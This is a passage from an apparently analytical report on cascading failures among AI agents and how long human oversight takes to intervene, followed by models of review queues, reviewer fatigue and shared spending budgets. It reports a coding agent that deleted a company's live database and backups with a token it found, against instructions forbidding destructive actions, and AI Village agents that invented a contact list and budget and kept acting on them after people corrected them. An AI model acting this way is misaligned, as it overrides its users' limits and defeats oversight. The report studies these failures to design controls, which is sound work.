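Those new computers often lacked working network connections, because another system had its own backlog. The health checks for load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, then removed machines that appeared faulty and put them back when the next check succeeded. This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered the automatic removal of even more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal and returned the healthy machines to service. Most services had recovered by 2:20 p.m., though some customers' data warehouses were not available until early the next morning.

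AWS could restore nearly all of its own systems, but some of its customers' losses were permanent, such as phone calls that businesses missed because callers got a busy tone. AWS published no estimate of its customers' losses. Its support centre also failed. AWS had designed the centre to bypass an account-checking system if that system gave no usable response, but the system returned wrong answers, which led the centre to lock out legitimate users.

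Another cloud failure shows that reversing the first action may not end the disruption it caused. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how an automated process at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Railway regained access at 22:29, at most 19 minutes after the trouble began. Six minutes later, its stored routing information started to expire. Customers' software on Amazon's machines and on Railway's own was still running, but traffic could not reach it. The outage lasted about eight hours because Railway had to recover its disks, computers and network separately after Google lifted the suspension.

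### The list that never existed

The AI Village's four-day search for an invented contact list remains one of the clearest recorded cases of a false belief spreading through a group of AI agents. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that the agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, so a list of 93 contacts would have been just what they needed.

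When the agents could not find the list, they tried to rebuild it. An agent running Claude Opus 4 searched its mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a similar list and added three venues it had written to, and OpenAI's o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets. The original list was an invention, but the agents now had a file with real addresses in it and were one step away from emailing people outside the experiment.

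An earlier invention by o3, a budget for the event, went further. o3 began looking for a venue based on that budget, and Sonnet then began negotiating with one by email before learning that the price was $7,500. The agents had no money, which is probably the main reason the invented budget did not lead to a booking.

Several people told the agents that the contact list did not exist, but the agents kept looking. Any viewer could write in the group chat at the time, and according to AI Village, some helped while others trolled the agents or sent them on random quests, so the correction arrived through the same channel as the jokes. The incident shows that telling agents about an error may not stop them. However, the four days are a poor guide to how long a company would take to stop its own agents, because the organisers avoid intervening so they can see what the agents do.

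AI Digest's project timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, reproduces a message in which an organiser told the agents that no sign-up responses had gone missing. The organiser suspected that one agent had hallucinated the missing responses and "then you all recorded it to your memory". (The summary around the message is AI-written and carries a warning that it may contain errors.) Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how this happens. Within a session, an agent can often check a claim against its action log, but after several rounds of summarising only the conclusion is left, and the next agent treats it as fact.

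### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The two main accounts come from PocketOS's founder and from Railway, which hosted the database, and each had reasons to stress the other's mistakes.

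Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of an incident at PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a login credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for an access token (a string that works like a password for software) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. In nine seconds, one command deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

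The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested. When asked afterwards to explain what it had done, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this text as a confession, but a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to whatever caused its earlier output. The command and the token are better evidence. They show that the agent's credential allowed an action its instructions prohibited, and that neither the harness nor the host's software blocked the command.

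Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while people were arriving at rental desks to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

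Railway recovered the database and the customer got all its data back, according to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware quoted a later message from Crane that confirmed the recovery. The permanent loss was therefore the disruption and the repair work. Crane's first account overstated that loss, but it was based on the information available at the time.

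Crane had good reason to fear that the volume was permanently lost. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same command and asked about recovery. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but not one made through the API, the interface for software, which agents use. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to API deletions.

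The two sides still disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower types that already existed and says that the token in this incident had the broadest access available, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

In the PocketOS incident, a single agent decided on the deletion, found a way to do it and carried it out. No other AI agent acted on the result, so the incident was not a cascade in the sense used here. The agent was also working on an assigned task, although it started the deletion unprompted. The other Cursor incidents that Crane lists followed the same pattern. In one, a user asked for help finding duplicate articles and watched the tool delete a dissertation and the operating system.

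### Amazon's disputed outages

Accounts of Amazon's outages in March 2026 still differ, whereas those of the PocketOS incident converged within days. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises reports by the *Financial Times* and the broadcaster CNBC, both based on internal documents. Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, and in the longest, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. According to the *Financial Times*, a document for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed that reference before the meeting. CNBC reported a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical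 systems.

Amazon rejected this account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. In the one case it acknowledged, Amazon said an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It did not identify which outage this was, and it blamed user error and systems that let the error spread too far.

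By Amazon's own description, an old page led an AI tool to make a false statement, an engineer trusted it, and the shop's systems passed the effect on to customers. The engineer stood between the tool and the action but did not catch the error. This sequence is the same whether the incident is classified as an AI failure or as human error, and Amazon chose human error. It had done the same after a disruption at AWS in December 2025 that involved Kiro, an AI coding tool. GeekWire reported that Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagreed over that incident, which Amazon blamed on a user who had misconfigured access permissions. Amazon said the same could have happened with any tool.

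The conflict over Amazon matters mainly because it shows how hard it is to count such cases consistently. If two informed parties can look at the same week and find either one AI-related incident or a pattern lasting months, totals will depend heavily on who is counting.

### Why chains of AI agents are thinly documented

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the security company Cyera, reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for monitoring and protecting AI systems, so it benefits from a large number. The count is reasonable evidence that accidents with agents are no longer just a few odd cases. It can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble, and the total alone does not show how many cases involved a single agent's mistake and how many involved a chain across several agents.

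Conventional automation produced the most damaging chains in the cases described here. The AI agent that did the most damage acted alone. In the AI Village, several agents shared a false belief, but there was no purchase or mailing. None of these records describes several AI agents making a chain of outside commitments, as in the invented retailer example.

Such cascades may be rare. The laboratory results give some reason to doubt this, because planted errors spread easily when they seemed authoritative. But those agents didn't have to deal with suppliers, invoices or bank limits, any of which could interrupt a chain in practice. A short list of incidents can't establish that the risk per chain is low without data on how many connected agents have run and for how many hours.

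Recent deployment is the better-supported explanation for the short record. By mid-2026, Reid and colleagues had not seen a company deliberately connect agents across several business functions. A failure that requires linked forecasting, purchasing and freight agents can't happen often when hardly any companies have linked them. If this explanation is right, the record will grow as companies connect more agents, and a short record now is no reassurance to a company about to connect its own.

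Reporting is also weak, and probably weakest for this kind of event. The public knows the details of Knight's failure because a regulator could demand them. AWS explained an outage that all its customers had noticed. Most accounts of accidents with AI agents begin with an angry customer or a leaked document, and later summaries can add errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), written by an AI system, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But the 30 hours appear to be how long Crane had waited for an answer about recovery when the post went up, and Railway did recover the data.

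A deleted database is easy to notice, but six unwanted orders, three freight bookings and a promotion would look like normal business until the stock failed to sell. The retailer might then blame a bad forecast. Customers would see no outage, and in most industries no rule would require the company to tell anyone. A company looking for past cascades would do better to search its returns, cancellation fees and write-offs than its log of system failures. It would also need records that link each purchase to the forecast behind it.

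## Estimating how much is committed before a person can intervene

Records that link each purchase to the forecast behind it can also help a company estimate, ahead of any cascade, how much its agents would commit before anyone could stop them. The company maps which agent reacts to which action, works out how long a person would need to intervene, and then adds up what those agents could commit in that time. The estimate will be rough, but it can change the company's plans. For the retailer with the twelvefold forecast, even a much faster response would have saved little.

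### Mapping which agent reacts to what

*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes such a map as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second uses the first's output or calls the first as a tool. An agent's descendants are all the agents you can reach from it by following the arrows. If the agent fails, every descendant may be working from bad data. The retailer's forecasting agent has four descendants and its marketing agent has none.

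To estimate commitments, the company also needs a delay and a limit for each reaction. The retailer's map would look like this:

| Event | Agent that reacts | Shortest delay | Limit on the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New forecast | Purchasing | 2 minutes | $50,000 per order, any number of orders |
| Orders placed | Treasury | 1 minute after the last order | $100,000 a day |
| Two orders placed | Freight | 3 minutes after the last order | $20,000 per booking, any number of bookings |
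| Transport booked | Marketing | 3 minutes after the last booking | $15,000 |

The delays should be the shortest in the company's logs, because an average would hide the runs that leave people the least time.

A list of permissions is not enough to draw the map, because some links between agents appear only in a record of what each agent reads and what prompts it to start. *Airlock* (2026), which describes a way to contain faults while a group of agents is running, points out that agents in separate branches read each other's files and stored conversations even when a single parent agent gave them all their permissions. The link between the retailer's purchasing and freight agents is also of this kind.

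*Recursive Governance* requires a graph without loops so that the agents can be put in order. A real map may well contain a loop, for example if the forecasting agent reads the order book that its own forecasts helped to fill. A time limit makes loops manageable, because each trip around a loop takes some minutes and only a limited number can happen before a person intervenes.

### Splitting up oversight latency

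Human oversight consists of monitoring and intervention, according to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. To intervene, the overseer has to understand that something needs to be done and also have the means to do it. Oversight latency covers the whole sequence, and a company can estimate it more reliably by timing the parts separately:

- Detection is the time from the seed fault until a check or a person registers that something is wrong. At the retailer, a spending check raises an alert at minute 20.
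- Notice is the time until someone with the authority to act reads the alert. The manager on duty reads it 5 minutes later.
- Understanding and decision take the manager another 15 minutes, including the choice to stop all five agents.
- The stop then needs 5 minutes to reach every agent.

The parts add up to 45 minutes, while the last commitment came at minute 15.

Different steps in the response caused the delay in the recorded incidents. Knight Capital's system sent emails naming the error 89 minutes before the market opened, but staff did not notice them. Buying an alarm that only detected errors sooner would have improved a step that was already fast. The AWS engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the source of their outage. In the AI Village, people noticed and understood the invented contact list, but their corrections took days to stop the agents.

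The last part is easy to underestimate because a stop has to reach agents that have not done anything wrong yet. In *Airlock*'s tests, later effects came from work that had not started when the alert fired, so cancelling the waiting calls would not have prevented those effects.

The figures also depend on when the alert arrives. Someone could plausibly notice it within five minutes on a weekday morning, but at 3 a.m. that could take several hours. Adding up average times gives the latency of an average incident, so a company deciding how much it can afford to lose should also add up the times for a bad night.

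### Adding up the commitments

The expected amount committed by minute L is the sum of a·p over every action that takes effect before L, where a is the amount the action commits and p is the chance that it follows from the seed fault. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses a similar sum to judge the risk of automated repairs to software services. For each service within a set number of links of the repair, it multiplies the service's weight by the probability that the repair affects it, then adds the results. A limit in minutes suits commitments better than a limit in links, because a chain of four quick reactions can finish before a single slow one.

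The retailer's chain is simple because each action was certain to follow from the one before. The table assumes that the orders and the bookings came one minute apart, and that a stop prevents any action due in that minute or later.

| Stop takes effect at | How the retailer might achieve this | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 45 | No change | $306,000 |
| Minute 25 | Immediate detection | $306,000 |
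| Minute 12 | Every part shortened by nearly three quarters | $276,000 |
| Minute 5 | Immediate detection, notice and decision | $120,000 |
| Minute 2 | The whole response within two minutes | $0 |

Immediate detection by itself would have saved no money. Shortening every part of the response by nearly three quarters would have saved $30,000, about a tenth of the total. Even if an alarm had gone off at minute 0 and someone had immediately decided to stop the agents, three orders would still have gone out during the 5 minutes the stop took to reach every agent.

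*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents at three AI companies, proposes a similar test that compares the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time needed for the alert and the stop, measured under a realistic workload with several runs at once. The retailer would fail by a wide margin because its first order went out after 2 minutes.

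A faster response helps more when agents would take more actions in the time it saves. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) simulated a system in which agents from several vendors warn each other about untrustworthy tools. Compared with having no such system, it reduced the spread of a fault by 61% when warnings took 55 milliseconds and by 58% when they took 500 milliseconds.

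A company should also calculate a worst case from its agents' authority limits, since the next fault may be larger than the last. The retailer's purchasing agent placed about one order a minute. If the faulty forecast had called for more stock, the agent could have placed 43 orders of $50,000 each before the stop at minute 45, committing $2.15 million without exceeding its limit. The treasury agent would soon have run out of credit for the deposits, but the suppliers would already have accepted the orders.

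### When each action triggers several more

The retailer's chain ended by itself after 12 actions, counting the forecast. Other chains may keep branching, and a simple growth model shows how quickly that can get out of hand. Suppose each action triggers R further actions on average after a delay d. Once k delays have passed, the expected number of actions is

N = 1 + R + R² + … + R^k

With R = 2 and a delay of 3 minutes, five delays fit into 15 minutes, so N = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. With R = 0.5, each round is half the size of the one before, and the total never reaches 2 however long the chain runs. The table shows the expected totals for a delay of 3 minutes.

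| R | After 15 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 171 | 1,312 |
| 2 | 63 | 2,047 | 65,535 |

(The first row is rounded and stays just below 2.)

Oversight latency matters a lot when R is above 1 but very little when R is well below 1. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) proves a threshold of this kind for agents that create other agents. In its model, each agent with authority to act proposes m helpers on average, and each helper receives authority with probability s, so R = ms. If R is below 1, the expected number of agents with authority, including the first, is 1/(1 − R). With four helpers per agent and a 20% chance of authority, R is 0.8 and the expected total is 5. At a 30% chance, R rises to 1.2 and the expected total has no limit. Helpers without authority don't count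 towards R, so a company can let agents create any number of helpers as long as few of them are allowed to act outside a test environment.

Averaging over a single finished chain always gives an R below 1, because earlier actions trigger every action except the first. In the retailer's chain, they triggered 11 of the 12 actions, an average of 11/12, or 0.92 per action. This average can't show whether the next chain would also stop. Separate figures for each agent are more useful. The retailer's one forecast triggered six orders, while each order triggered only half a booking on average, so the main danger lay in the first step.

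An alternative is to give each agent faulty input and measure its response. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) does this for errors in agents' output, then combines the measurements into a prediction for the whole system. The predictions captured how strongly errors spread in one system relative to another, which is enough to compare two designs but not to predict how many purchases a fault would cause.

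The growth model counts actions but not their cost, and a single large order can cost more than 62 small ones. It uses one value of R and one delay, although both differ between agents. It also gives an average, so some chains will be much longer than the figure for R = 0.5. Most importantly, the model puts no limit on growth, whereas a retailer's budget, suppliers or daily limits would stop its agents before they took 65,535 actions in 45 minutes.

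In the model that Xie and colleagues fitted to agent teams, a false claim spreads quickly in highly connected teams and in teams built around a hub, then levels off once every agent has adopted it. Commitments may keep growing after that, because an agent that has already adopted a false forecast can place another order every time the forecast triggers one.

Detection time may also change as a chain grows. A person would notice sixty-three unexpected orders sooner than two, but the orders may also produce sixty-three alerts for that same person to read, which could slow detection.

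### How queues lengthen latency

The retailer's manager read the alert after 5 minutes because little else needed attention. With more alerts, each one has to wait. Queueing theory has a formula for the simplest case, in which requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour and one reviewer handles them in order at an average rate of μ per hour, with handling times that also vary at random. The average time from arrival to clearance, in hours, is

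W = 1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who can handle 10 requests an hour spends 6 minutes on each. If requests arrive at 5 an hour, each takes 12 minutes on average to clear, including the wait. At 9 an hour the average is 60 minutes, and at 9.5 it is two hours. At 10 an hour or more, the queue tends to grow for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate.

The retailer's figures fit this formula. If the manager takes 15 minutes to understand an alert and decide what to do, they can handle four an hour. With one alert an hour, the average time to clearance is 20 minutes, which matches the example's 5 minutes of waiting and 15 minutes of work. With three alerts an hour, it would be 60 minutes, and the oversight latency would rise from 45 minutes to 85.

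*Queue & AI* (2026) models people who review AI drafts and finds that spending more time checking one draft brings the whole system closer to capacity, so other tasks wait longer. The effect is large when the system is already near capacity. If the reviewer who receives 9 requests an hour took six and a half minutes over each one instead of six, the average time to clearance would rise from one hour to more than four. That average applies to a queue that has been running for a long time. A reviewer who starts each morning with no backlog would not reach it in one shift, but the backlog would grow during the day.

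Adding a second reviewer can cut the average time to clearance by much more than half. With k reviewers, the queue is stable if requests sent to people arrive more slowly than kμ, the reviewers' combined handling rate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) writes the arrival rate as λr, where r is the share of cases the software declines to decide by itself. At 9 requests an hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average time to clearance from 60 minutes to about 7.5. Keeping one reviewer but sending them only half of the requests would cut it to about 11 minutes.

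Agents with similar accuracy can need people to review very different shares of their work. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called READY, in which two systems were 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each system produced 25 actions an hour, the first would send 9.8 requests an hour for review and the second 7.4. With a single reviewer who can handle 10 an hour, requests would take an average of five hours to clear for the first system and 23 minutes for the second.

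These calculations assume that requests arrive independently, but requests in a cascade do not. If six orders reach an idle reviewer within five minutes, the reviewer will finish the last one about 36 minutes after the first arrived, even though the average load that day may be tiny. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, recommends that studies of capacity vary how closely requests cluster as well as how many arrive on average. It also warns that always taking the request with the earliest deadline can leave requests that aren't labelled urgent waiting indefinitely. An alert about an odd forecast might well not be labelled urgent.

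The facts behind a request can also change while it waits for approval. A price or stock level that justified an order at 9 a.m. may be out of date by the time someone approves it. *ZeroGate* therefore requires a second check after the wait. It also requires that a request that times out never be treated as approved.

### What human reviewers catch

When a reviewer reads an alert about a faulty action, finds nothing wrong and closes the alert, the delay before intervention continues, even though a queue formula counts the request as resolved.

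In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Each person completed six short programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the visible checks but broke a written requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants still missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

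In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than the required check. But in 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check itself. One task involved totalling a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, since the balance should be zero. In five cases, the participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant. Similarly, a manager at the retailer could not have found the fault by confirming that all six orders were under $50,000.

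Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is probably repair time, so the figures don't show that participants would have caught the remaining defects with five more minutes of reading. Still, a short review time seems to be a poor measure of success. If a company sets a target of 6 minutes per request, its queue may stay short because reviewers are missing defects.

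A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The overall rate of 39% is therefore not a reliable estimate for a purchasing manager, but it is a better starting assumption than 100%. At that rate, a fault would need two or three independent reviews on average before someone fixed it.

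Reid and colleagues call the broader problem oversight saturation. Agents produce more actions than people can properly examine, and reviewers begin to trust the output too readily or approve requests by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a failure gets through, so a lack of incidents doesn't prove that review is working. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time, and tracking signs of strain such as how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they reject something. When the load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. They don't say what the maximum should be, and it probably differs too much between jobs for a general number to be useful.

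*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens without such a maximum. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a fixed number of requests, then becomes steadily less reliable. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so the percentages don't measure how real reviewers perform. The simulation does show that requiring approval for every action can be less safe than requiring it selectively, if fatigue is roughly as strong as Turan assumes.

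Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also does lasting damage to people's ability to oversee them, unlike fatigue, which passes after a rest. People who rarely do a task themselves get less practice at judging evidence and spotting what looks wrong. They also lose track of what the system is doing, because they see only the requests it sends them. Because the agent usually works well, they have few occasions to notice the decline, yet they have to take over when the situation is most unusual. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

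The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own reports. The coding study gives it little direct support. Participants who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did, while skilled programmers fixed more than beginners. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, after participants had seen the results of their first three tasks, though practice may explain part of the rise. A single-session study can't measure the loss of skill over months, but this one suggests that regular feedback about missed defects may help counteract it.

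Many organisations currently avoid the problem by letting agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people working on 86 agent systems in use or in pilot projects. Of the 60 who answered a question about step limits, 68% said their agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about checking the agents' work, 74% used human evaluation, the most common method. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events. The survey closed in October 2025, so present practice may be less restrictive.

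A limit on each agent's steps also constrains a group less than it constrains a single agent. If five agents may each take ten steps before a person checks, the group may take fifty. The retailer's purchasing agent placed six orders and no other agent took more than three actions, so a limit of ten would not have stopped any of them.

### Faster review, automated review or slower commitment

In the growth model, the number of actions depends on how many delays fit into the oversight latency, so halving the latency has the same effect as doubling the delay. With R = 2, a latency of 45 minutes and a delay of 3 minutes, either change reduces the expected total from 65,535 actions to 255. People disagree about which change is more practical, and about whether a person needs to be involved in every review.

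Those who want to improve human review can point to how much time is wasted. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search and summarise agents' logs, and a diagram of how information flows between the agents. These should help a manager understand an alert sooner. More reviewers would shorten the queue. But if a company speeds up review too much, people will stop examining what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues, who also want to keep people involved, recommend adding deliberate points of friction to the software and training and rotating reviewers, which might well make each review slower.

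Automated review can be extremely fast and, like the automatic pause in the flash crash, doesn't have to wait for a person. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource and suggests that automated supervisors could help where it runs out. It also raises the problem of how a supervisor, human or machine, can oversee a more capable system. Another problem is that models share blind spots. In Pan and colleagues' case studies, every team that used a model as a judge paired it with human review. Some of these teams sent experts the cases in which the judge had low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

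Slower commitment can work even if reviewers don't get any faster. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* argues that consequential actions should pause before they take effect, because an intervention that comes too late can't prevent anything. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies a similar idea to reviewers' workload. An institution caps review time at, for example, 100 hours a week, and any work beyond that waits. The cap prevents reviewers from being overloaded, however much work arrives, but it doesn't limit the wait. If work needing 110 hours of review arrives every week, the backlog grows by 10 hours a week. Slower commitment therefore protects a company only if unreviewed actions stay blocked, and it can become expensive if too many actions need review.

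Delay is also a drawback in itself, though many businesses may be able to tolerate it. Of the 53 respondents who answered Pan and colleagues' question about response times, 66% could accept waits of minutes or longer, including 17% who had set no limit. This is indirect evidence, because the question was about how long an agent may take to answer, not how long a payment may be held back. An agent defending a network against an intruder can't wait an hour for approval, but an order for stock that will take weeks to arrive usually can.

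A company can appoint a person to oversee its AI agents, as the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and still have a chain of agents finish before that person has read the first alert. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's approach to human oversight suits agents poorly because they are meant to operate largely without people. The paper also points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems.

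For chains as quick as the retailer's, the calculation favours delaying commitments. A faster manager would have saved a tenth of the money at best. Even a perfect automated reviewer would have let three orders through unless the retailer also shortened the 5 minutes it took to stop the chain. If a chain takes days, as it might when each agent runs once a night, an ordinary review the next morning could be fast enough, and delaying every action would only slow the work down.

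## Setting a shared budget for the whole group of agents

A shared action budget limits what a chain of agents can commit even if nobody responds in time. With one in place, the retailer's harness would have blocked some of the actions that committed $306,000. A budget applies equally to faulty and sound orders, so the retailer has to weigh how much it can afford to lose against how much ordinary work it is willing to interrupt.

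### Why separate checks can't protect a joint limit

Suppose two agents share a budget of 10, and each keeps a record of only its own spending. They can break the budget in four steps:

1. Neither agent has spent anything.
2. Agent A wants to spend 6. Its own total would be 6, which is below 10, so its check passes.
3. Agent B also wants to spend 6. A's purchase does not appear in B's record, so B's own total would be 6 too, and its check passes.
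4. The two agents have now spent 12.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives this example and proves the general case as Proposition 3.3. For two or more agents and any budget B of at least 1, two agents can each spend B from the same starting point, for a total of 2B. In database terms, such purchases are not "invariant-confluent", meaning that two changes can each be valid from the same starting state but break a rule once both take effect.

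Stricter checks on each agent protect the budget B only if the agents' individual limits add up to B or less. If agent i may spend at most c_i, then m agents can together spend up to c_1 + c_2 + … + c_m. With a budget of 10, limits of 7 and 3 would work, but 6 and 6 would not. The retailer's limits fail this test because the purchasing agent may place any number of orders of up to $50,000 each.

Two agents can overspend a shared budget of 10 even when both can read the total. If both read it before either has spent anything, each finds 10 available and spends 6. To prevent this, some component has to check the total and update it in a single step.

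### What happened when agents could see the total

Heng tested this on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner writes a plan, an executor runs commands and a verifier checks the result. The team shared a limit of 20 commands. All the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, and each arrangement had five runs.

| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded 20 commands | Commands per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
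| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Harness refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

The harness kept every team within the limit because it refuses any command after the 20th. Showing agents an accurate count lowered the median from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five teams still overspent. Proposition 3.3 doesn't explain the overspending by itself, since agents that take turns and can see the count could stop at 20. The model presumably gave the limit less weight than finishing the task. Heng concludes that any limit spanning several agents needs an owner, meaning a component that can refuse an action.

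Five runs of one task with one model are a small sample. Overspending in four of five runs is consistent with a true overspending rate anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Another model might also obey the count more reliably. Still, the difference between showing the count and enforcing it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024, one-sided test).

Enforcement didn't visibly reduce the teams' progress. Their average score for partial progress was 0.874, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams that ran about three times as many commands. Most of the extra commands seem to have achieved little, but a company can't assume the same of orders blocked under its budget.

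### A ledger or escrow quotas

A ledger handles one request at a time, so two agents can't spend the same money. If an action would take the total over the budget, the harness blocks it.

Escrow quotas come from a database problem. When a transaction updated a record, such as the number of items in stock, older systems locked the record until the transaction finished. That was tolerable for a fraction of a second but not for a long transaction, particularly one that waited for a person. O'Neil, in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), proposed setting aside only the quantity the transaction needed. If a warehouse has 100 items and one transaction sets aside 60, others can still claim up to 40 without waiting. If the first transaction fails, its 60 become available again. The database grants a claim only if it can honour that claim regardless of which earlier ones go through.

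O'Neil's claims were temporary and were stored in a single database. An escrow quota extends the idea by reserving an agent's share before the agent has a specific purchase to make.

| | Ledger | Escrow quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Check before each action | A request to the central record | Local |
| Unused budget | Open to any agent | Open only to the agent that holds it |
| Central record unavailable | All agents stop, or the limit lapses | Agents continue within their quotas |
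| New agent joins | It draws on the same budget | Someone has to divide the budget again |

Speed is rarely a good reason to prefer quotas for business agents. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that checks budgets and permissions before each action. On an otherwise idle laptop processor, 99% of its checks took no more than about a quarter of a millisecond, excluding network delays. Even if a network added a tenth of a second, the retailer's purchasing agent, which places one order a minute, would hardly slow down. Quotas make more sense for agents that act many times a second or often lose their connection.

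The ledger is usually more flexible than quotas, but it makes every agent depend on one component. If the ledger fails, the company must choose between stopping every agent and letting them act with no joint limit. Muruaga's design denies an action whenever the information needed to authorise it is missing. This is the safer choice for purchases, but it means a ledger fault can stop the whole business.

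A company can also combine the two. *Agent Contracts* (2026) divides most of a budget among the agents and keeps a reserve of about 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. The shares can be equal, proportional to the expected difficulty of each agent's work, or set by a coordinator after the agents submit requests. When an agent finishes, its unused share goes into a pool for the others. A quota can then rise during the day, so the pool needs its own ledger to stop two agents from claiming the same leftover money.

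### The retailer with a budget of $100,000

Suppose the retailer gives its agents a joint budget of $100,000, and the forecasting agent makes the same mistake as before. The table compares using a single ledger to setting separate quotas of $70,000 for purchasing, $20,000 for freight and $10,000 for marketing.

| Action | Amount | Ledger | Quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | $40,000 | Admitted | Admitted |
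| Second order | $40,000 | Admitted | Refused |
| Third to sixth orders | $40,000 each | Refused | Refused |
| Freight for two orders | $18,000 | Admitted | Not attempted |
| Promotion | $12,000 | Refused | Not attempted |
| **Total committed** | | **$98,000** | **$40,000** |
| **Budget unused** | | **$2,000** | **$60,000** |

Under the quotas, the purchasing agent can't place a second order, because that would bring its spending to $80,000, above its $70,000 share. The freight agent makes one booking for every two orders, so it has nothing to book. Without a booking, nothing triggers the marketing agent.

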